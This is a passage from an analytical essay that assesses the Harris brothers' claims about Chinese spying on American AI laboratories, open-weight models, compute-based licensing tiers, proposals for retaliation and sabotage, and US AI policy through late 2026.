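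He cited the history of SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, as evidence that TSMC is vulnerable. SMIC's founder, Richard Chang, had worked at TSMC, which sued SMIC in 2003 and 2004 for stealing its secrets. The lawsuits are good evidence that manufacturing knowledge can leak to the mainland, but they are twenty years old, and nobody has publicly shown that China altered an AI chip on its way to an American laboratory. Jeremie also exaggerated when he told Rogan that Taiwan was the only place that could make such chips. According to the brothers' own report, TSMC's factory in Arizona could already produce the silicon for millions of AI processors a year. The bottleneck was packaging, the step that joins chips to memory and to one another, which TSMC did almost entirely in Taiwan.

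### The public cases

There is no doubt that people have tried to spy on AI laboratories. The Harrises cite a Chinese hacking group that sent fraudulent emails to OpenAI employees. OpenAI called the group SweetSpecter and reported in October 2024 that its defences had kept the emails out of employees' work accounts.

In 2023 Chinese state hackers used a key they had stolen from Microsoft to read the email of senior American officials. The breach is worrying for the laboratories because Microsoft also hosted OpenAI's models, but the hackers' known targets were email accounts.

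The clearest case of theft involving AI is the one against Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer. According to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, a San Francisco jury convicted him in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets, for taking thousands of pages of confidential material to benefit China. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) adds that the documents concerned AI chip technology and that he wanted to build a start-up in China. One trade secrets count can carry ten years in prison. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports that on 1 September the judge sentenced him to a year less a day and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution.

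Ding's conviction shows that an employee could take a large amount of valuable material from one of the best-defended companies in the industry, although he took designs and documents, not model weights. Prosecutors described his motive as ordinary ambition, so his case does not fit well with the brothers' emphasis on threats to employees' relatives. A laboratory that watched only for employees under pressure from Beijing could easily miss someone like him.

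*The New York Times* reported in 2024 that a hacker had got into an internal OpenAI forum in early 2023. Employees discussed new technology there, but the hacker did not reach the systems where the company built its models. OpenAI told its staff and board, but not the public or the FBI, because it believed the hacker was a private individual with no connection to a foreign government. The secrecy partly supports the brothers' argument, because it shows that outsiders can't take a company's silence as proof that nothing happened, but it does not help them show that China was responsible.

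The disputes of 2026 were about distillation, a different way of acquiring a model's abilities. A developer puts a great many questions to a strong model and trains a weaker one on the answers. In February Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of doing this to its Claude models, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to Congress. If the accusations are right, Chinese companies were copying American models on a large scale without breaking into a laboratory. That also counts somewhat against the idea that China already had everything, because a company holding Claude's weights would have little need to collect its answers this way. But an intelligence service might have the weights and keep them from commercial firms.

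No public case shows China holding the stolen weights of a leading American model, perhaps partly because weights are hard to steal. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think-tank report that draws on 21 experts, points out that the files run to terabytes, so nobody can memorise them and they are difficult to move out unnoticed. Ideas are much easier to steal. Researchers told the brothers that a single insight could make training ten times more efficient and that one expert could explain it to another in ten minutes. Theft of ideas is the most credible version of the espionage claim, but also the hardest to test, because a conversation leaves no trace on a server.

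To show how much such insights are worth, the Harris brothers credit three techniques in DeepSeek's V3 model with a more than tenfold gain in efficiency, but DeepSeek's engineers developed those techniques in China and published them. The brothers concede that Chinese laboratories would be serious competitors even without spying, so a strong Chinese model is not in itself evidence of theft.

### Published weights

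In 2024 the brothers told Rogan that American open-weight models, which anyone can download and so nobody has to steal, were helping China catch up. They said these models trailed the best closed ones by 12 to 18 months. Their claim about China gained some support later that year, when Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had used Llama, a model published by Meta, to build a tool for gathering intelligence.

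The situation has since reversed. By December 2026 the best open-weight model was Chinese, and it trailed the best closed models by only about three months.

The brothers were right that open weights would spread advanced capabilities, but they expected those weights to come from the United States. The open models American companies release are now weaker than the best Chinese ones, so withholding them would deny China little. Stealing the weights of a model that an American company keeps private, however, could still save a Chinese laboratory months of work.

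## What they ask governments to do

In 2024 the Harris brothers wanted the US government to regulate American AI companies. A year later, after their research into Chinese spying, they wanted America to retaliate for China's covert attacks and to be able to slow China's AI programme.

### Licences for large models

The argument for regulation starts with competition. A laboratory that holds a model back for safety work loses customers to its rivals. Harris, Harris and Beall (2024) argued in *Defense in Depth*, the action plan for the State Department, that this pressure makes laboratories build up capabilities at the expense of safety and security, though their own executives acknowledge the dangers. If no company can be careful alone without losing business, the government has to set a minimum standard for all of them.

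They wanted the president to act first by introducing interim safeguards, setting up an observatory to track advanced AI, and imposing controls on the chip supply chain. Agencies would meanwhile write contingency plans and pay for safety research. Congress would then create a regulator, the Frontier AI Systems Administration, to license the development and release of advanced AI, and would make developers civilly and criminally liable for serious harm. Finally, the United States would seek a treaty and an International AI Agency to check that countries complied with it.

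A licensing system needs a rule for which models it covers. Harris and colleagues started from "breakout" time, the time someone would need to train a system from scratch that matched the best existing one. Their example aimed for a breakout time of 18 months for a model equal to GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Doing that many in 18 months would take roughly 1,100 of Nvidia's H100 chips running at 40% of their top speed. So a government that wanted 18 months' warning would have to keep unlicensed clusters below about that size, and lower the limit as training methods improved.

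The full plan turned this idea into tiers. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reviewed the tiers in *On the Gladstone Report* (2024) and suggested higher limits.

| Rule | Starts at (plan's example) | Starts at (Mowshowitz) |
|---|---|---|
| Basic checks | 10²³ operations | 10²⁴ |
| Approval needed, weights kept secret | 10²⁴ | 10²⁵ at the lowest, more likely 10²⁶ |
| No training at all | 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ at the lowest, more likely 10²⁸ |

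GPT-4 already exceeded the plan's limit for a ban. Mowshowitz shared most of the brothers' worries but thought the limit unreasonable. He expected limits that low to drive AI development abroad, mostly to friendly countries such as Britain. Gladstone replied that the numbers only illustrated the method and that regulators should choose their own. The plan's summary does make that clear, but Mowshowitz answered that people would treat the examples as proposals, and many did.

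A limit on computing power also weakens with time, because developers learn to build equally capable systems with less of it, and a legal limit gives them another reason to try. Jeremie answered in VentureBeat's *Action plan long in the making provides policy guidelines to avoid catastrophic AI risks* that the plan set the framework and left such details open. That works only if the regulator keeps tightening its limits, against the wishes of companies that have already built systems to meet the old ones.

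The restrictions on open-weight models drew particular criticism. *Time* reported that the plan raised the possibility of prison for people who published the weights of powerful models. Edouard told VentureBeat that open models helped safety research, but that developers could not recall one after somebody turned it into a weapon. In that case, he said, "you just take the damage". In July 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration recommended gathering evidence first and restricting open models only if the risks passed set thresholds. It also admitted that the government couldn't yet monitor many of those risks. That gap supports the brothers' call for an observatory more than their call for a ban.

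The plan offered too little evidence for its proposals. Lab staff privately told Gladstone there was a 4% to 20% chance that AI would have "global and irreversible" effects during 2024. The year passed without a catastrophe, which is consistent with those odds, but Mowshowitz pointed out that the phrase could include swinging an election. He also thought that a few alarming quotations from about 200 conversations would not persuade an informed sceptic, and that the plan did not answer the objection that governments regulate badly or end up serving the largest companies.

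Greg Allen, a think-tank analyst, told *Time* that the government was extremely unlikely to ban training above a threshold. The treaty looked even less likely, and Mowshowitz could find no explanation of why China would sign it.

### From regulation to retaliation

By 2025 the brothers no longer relied on an agreement with China. Jeremie said on The Cognitive Revolution that any deal would need a way to check compliance, and that the hardware to do this did not exist. According to Speak, he was blunter with Rogan, citing China's entry into the World Trade Organization as a case where Beijing signed a document and then ignored its commitments.

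Their second premise is that people may be unable to control a superintelligence. Jeremie complained that people who work on AI and national security fall into two camps, each accepting only one of these premises. Those who fear loss of control think a deal is the only solution, so they persuade themselves that China would honour it. Officials who have dealt with China rule out a deal, then assume that engineers must be able to solve the control problem. His account is a shrewd description of how people reason when a conclusion frightens them, but some people accept both premises and still disagree with the brothers. Nathan Labenz granted that America cannot currently trust China, and concluded that it should work to create the conditions for trust.

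The third premise is that defence alone will fail. Edouard told Rogan that a clever and dedicated opponent will eventually get through any defence, and that countries stay safe because attackers expect consequences. He compared countries to two street gangs whose territories stay quiet because each knows the other would hit back. He was talking about sub-threshold action, meaning sabotage, spying or harassment kept below the level that would provoke war. In his view America had left such attacks unanswered for years, so its opponents kept trying slightly worse ones. He also thought a country could not know whether its capabilities worked until it used them.

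The brothers therefore conclude that America must be able to retaliate and to slow China's AI development. Jeremie said America could already slow China if it chose to, and that officials needed a serious discussion about when and how. If China fell further behind, America would have more time for safety work, and might consider "potentially not even having to make that final leap" to superintelligence.

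Slowing China would remove one reason to hurry, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would still be racing one another. In 2024 the brothers called that competition a key driver of the danger. American companies could use up the time gained by sabotaging China's efforts unless someone restrains them too, so the 2025 strategy still needs something like the regulator from the 2024 plan.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

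Dan Hendrycks, who advises Elon Musk's company xAI, took a similar line in *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argued that a great power would sabotage any rival's attempt to build a superintelligence that could dominate it, starting with covert interference and attacking data centres if necessary. Because every power knows this, none can expect to win by racing ahead. They called this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

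Jeremie objected that the threat is not mutual enough. He told Rogan that China had penetrated American infrastructure, much of it built with Chinese parts, in a way that America had not penetrated China's. The best public evidence of Chinese penetration is a February 2024 warning from US agencies about Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group. They said it had got into the networks of American energy, water, transport and communications operators so that it could disrupt them in a crisis. Outsiders can't check Jeremie's comparison, because America keeps its own access to Chinese systems secret. If he is right, America would also suffer more in an exchange of sabotage. That is a reason to repair its defences before starting one, and Jeremie wanted America to reach parity first.

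A bigger difficulty for both proposals is judging how close a rival is to superintelligence. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, and an attack is hard to miss. Mutual malfunction requires a state to strike when it judges that a rival is close, and a mistaken judgement would start the conflict. Even with Anthropic's cooperation, METR could give only a wide range for how much the company's research had sped up, and a foreign intelligence service would usually know less.

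Sabotage disguised as an accident also fails to deter. The brothers' own example is Stuxnet, a computer worm, generally attributed to America and Israel, that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2009. Edouard admired it because the damage was meant to look accidental. But deterrence requires the other side to know who attacked it and why, and a government that thinks it has had an accident knows neither. Secret sabotage can still delay a programme, though the delay may be short. Iran replaced about a thousand centrifuges, and its stock of enriched uranium kept growing.

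### Two attacks that may not have been attacks

Edouard's main evidence that America was ignoring attacks was that 911 emergency lines had failed in four states at once. He said the systems were unrelated and that the Biden administration immediately called it an accident. Jeremie added that such statements often came before investigators could have reached the site. Edouard's description fits the outages of 17 April 2024 in Nebraska, Nevada, South Dakota and Texas. Lumen, a telecoms company that served the first three states, said the next day that all three outages happened because workers from another firm had cut a fibre cable while installing a light pole. The local authorities in Texas blamed a mobile phone carrier. The Federal Communications Commission opened an inquiry, but no agency has publicly blamed a foreign state.

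He was just as certain about Havana syndrome, the headaches, dizziness and other symptoms that American officials first reported in Cuba in 2016. He said an adversary injured embassy staff in Havana, saw no reaction, and moved on to Vienna and then to American soil. But in an assessment updated in January 2025, five of seven US intelligence agencies judged it very unlikely that a foreign adversary was responsible. One of the other two saw a roughly even chance that a foreign actor had used a new weapon on a small number of people. The other thought such a weapon might exist but had probably not caused the reported cases. Some members of Congress have accused the agencies of dismissing the evidence too readily, so the question remains open. Rogan's audience did not hear that the cause was disputed.

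These errors matter more for retaliation than for defence. Stronger emergency lines are useful whether a spy or a construction crew cuts the cable, but retaliating for a construction accident would be an unprovoked attack.

### Escalation and the case for a deal

The brothers expected people to call their agenda escalatory, and argued that passivity causes escalation. Edouard compared passivity to Britain's appeasement of Hitler, in which each concession invited the next demand. Their argument is reasonable for cut undersea cables or hacked power companies, where a proportionate response can set a limit. But if China's leaders value superintelligence as highly as Jeremie does, they will see a campaign against their most advanced AI as a threat to the country's survival, and may not treat it as below the threshold of armed conflict.

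Such a campaign could also create the race it is meant to win, because Beijing would have good reason to hide its best laboratories, protect them and give them more money. According to the brothers, DeepSeek was still working largely outside the Communist Party's control in 2024, and its chief executive embarrassed Beijing by saying in an interview that American chip controls hurt. That is hard to reconcile with a tightly run national rush to superintelligence. By November 2024, however, a commission that advises Congress on China was recommending a Manhattan Project for human-level AI.

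People can support an agreement without trusting China. If superintelligence may escape anyone's control, China's leaders have a selfish reason to avoid building it. Edouard suggested another reason, which is that a dictator with such a system would no longer need his own colleagues. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither side gave up much, but this shows that the two governments can agree on something about AI.

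Verification is the harder problem, and past arms treaties have a mixed record. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 ban on biological weapons, which had no inspections, and secretly ran a huge weapons programme. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles let each side inspect the other's sites, and together they destroyed more than 2,600 missiles. For AI, Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that chips should occasionally save a copy of the weights they are training, so that inspectors could check what a data centre had been used for. Nobody has yet built a system that would satisfy two hostile governments. Jeremie is right that America can't rely on such a deal today, but that is also a reason to pay engineers to make one possible. The 2025 strategy is weaker for giving this so little attention.

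### Chips, power plants and a shared key

The Harrises wanted export controls, the government limits on selling chips and chipmaking equipment abroad, to treat China as a single buyer, because the state can demand anything that a private company has. Edouard complained that America still decides company by company who may buy much of this equipment. He described two neighbouring Chinese factories, one allowed to buy American machines and one not, joined by a bridge for carrying silicon across. Jeremie added that Huawei could set up subsidiaries faster than officials could blacklist them.

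The Harrises left out that limits on the most advanced AI chips have covered all of China since October 2022. But the loophole was real, and in September 2025 the Commerce Department addressed it by extending its blacklist to companies at least half owned by a listed one. It suspended that rule for a year in November 2025 as part of a trade truce with Beijing.

Edouard also noticed that chip-equipment executives warned officials that controls would ruin them, then told investors the effect would be small. He said that shareholders can sue over a lie, but nothing happens to an executive who misleads the government. Knowingly lying to federal officials is a crime, but prosecutors would struggle to prove that a gloomy business forecast was a deliberate lie.

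The brothers have suggested that their investigation helped bring about the chip controls, but the dates do not fit for the original rules, which the Commerce Department announced on 7 October 2022. Work on the action plan began that same month, according to VentureBeat. The brothers had been briefing officials before then and could have influenced them that way. Their research could have contributed to the stricter rules of October 2023, though there is no public evidence that it did.

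On energy, Jeremie wanted exemptions from environmental review and time limits on lawsuits. A data centre company had told him that a new gas plant would take five to seven years, but only two if the government waived every regulation. The company would benefit from that waiver, and its estimate doesn't account for the supply of gas turbines, which manufacturers had sold years ahead by 2025.

Edouard blamed some of the delay on foreign money. He said state officials had told the brothers that, as far as they could tell, every group protesting against an energy project had funding from a hostile state, usually without knowing it. A few minutes later he conceded that one could not say this of all of them. There is public evidence of more limited interference. In 2018, Republican staff of the House science committee counted about 9,000 Russian social media posts on American energy from a three-year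 period. Those posts amplified existing arguments and do not show that Russia or China paid for the protests.

If the government built superintelligence itself, Jeremie wanted several people from different parts of it to approve important decisions, as he said they do with nuclear codes. This is a poor model for sharing power, because an American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the other people involved confirm the order and carry it out. Rogan objected that somebody could capture those officials. Edouard agreed, and said America needed only to be credibly better than China, which is a low standard for a system that the brothers think could make its owner all-powerful.

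### American policy in late 2026

The United States has not adopted the licensing system proposed in 2024. Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, according to Wilson Sonsini's *White House Releases America’s AI Action Plan*. This ended a requirement to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. The White House plan published that July contained more than 90 measures, including a proposal to withhold federal money from states with burdensome AI rules. California still passed a law that September requiring the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

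Chip policy also moved away from what the brothers wanted. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) described a change from restricting exports to promoting American technology abroad. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, with a quarter of the revenue going to the US government. Energy policy has been closer to what they wanted, since the administration has prioritised faster permits for data centres and their power supply.

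The government has also built up some of the monitoring they asked for. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation has tested several Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, but Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* found no public record of how agencies use the results. A newer executive order sets up classified tests of how well advanced models can carry out cyberattacks. The Federation of American Scientists explains in *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* that the order keeps to a voluntary approach and that the public cannot see which models it covers.

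People inside the AI industry have since made some of the same proposals as the 2024 agenda. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* asks for national rules on severe risks, including loss of control, and accepts that elected governments should make such decisions. After AI company employees asked governments to "pace" development, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* proposed thresholds for when AI that automates AI research becomes too dangerous, with incentives for companies to respond if they cross one. These thresholds would depend on what a system can do, which avoids the main weakness of the brothers' tiers, but someone would have to measure those capabilities reliably inside the companies.
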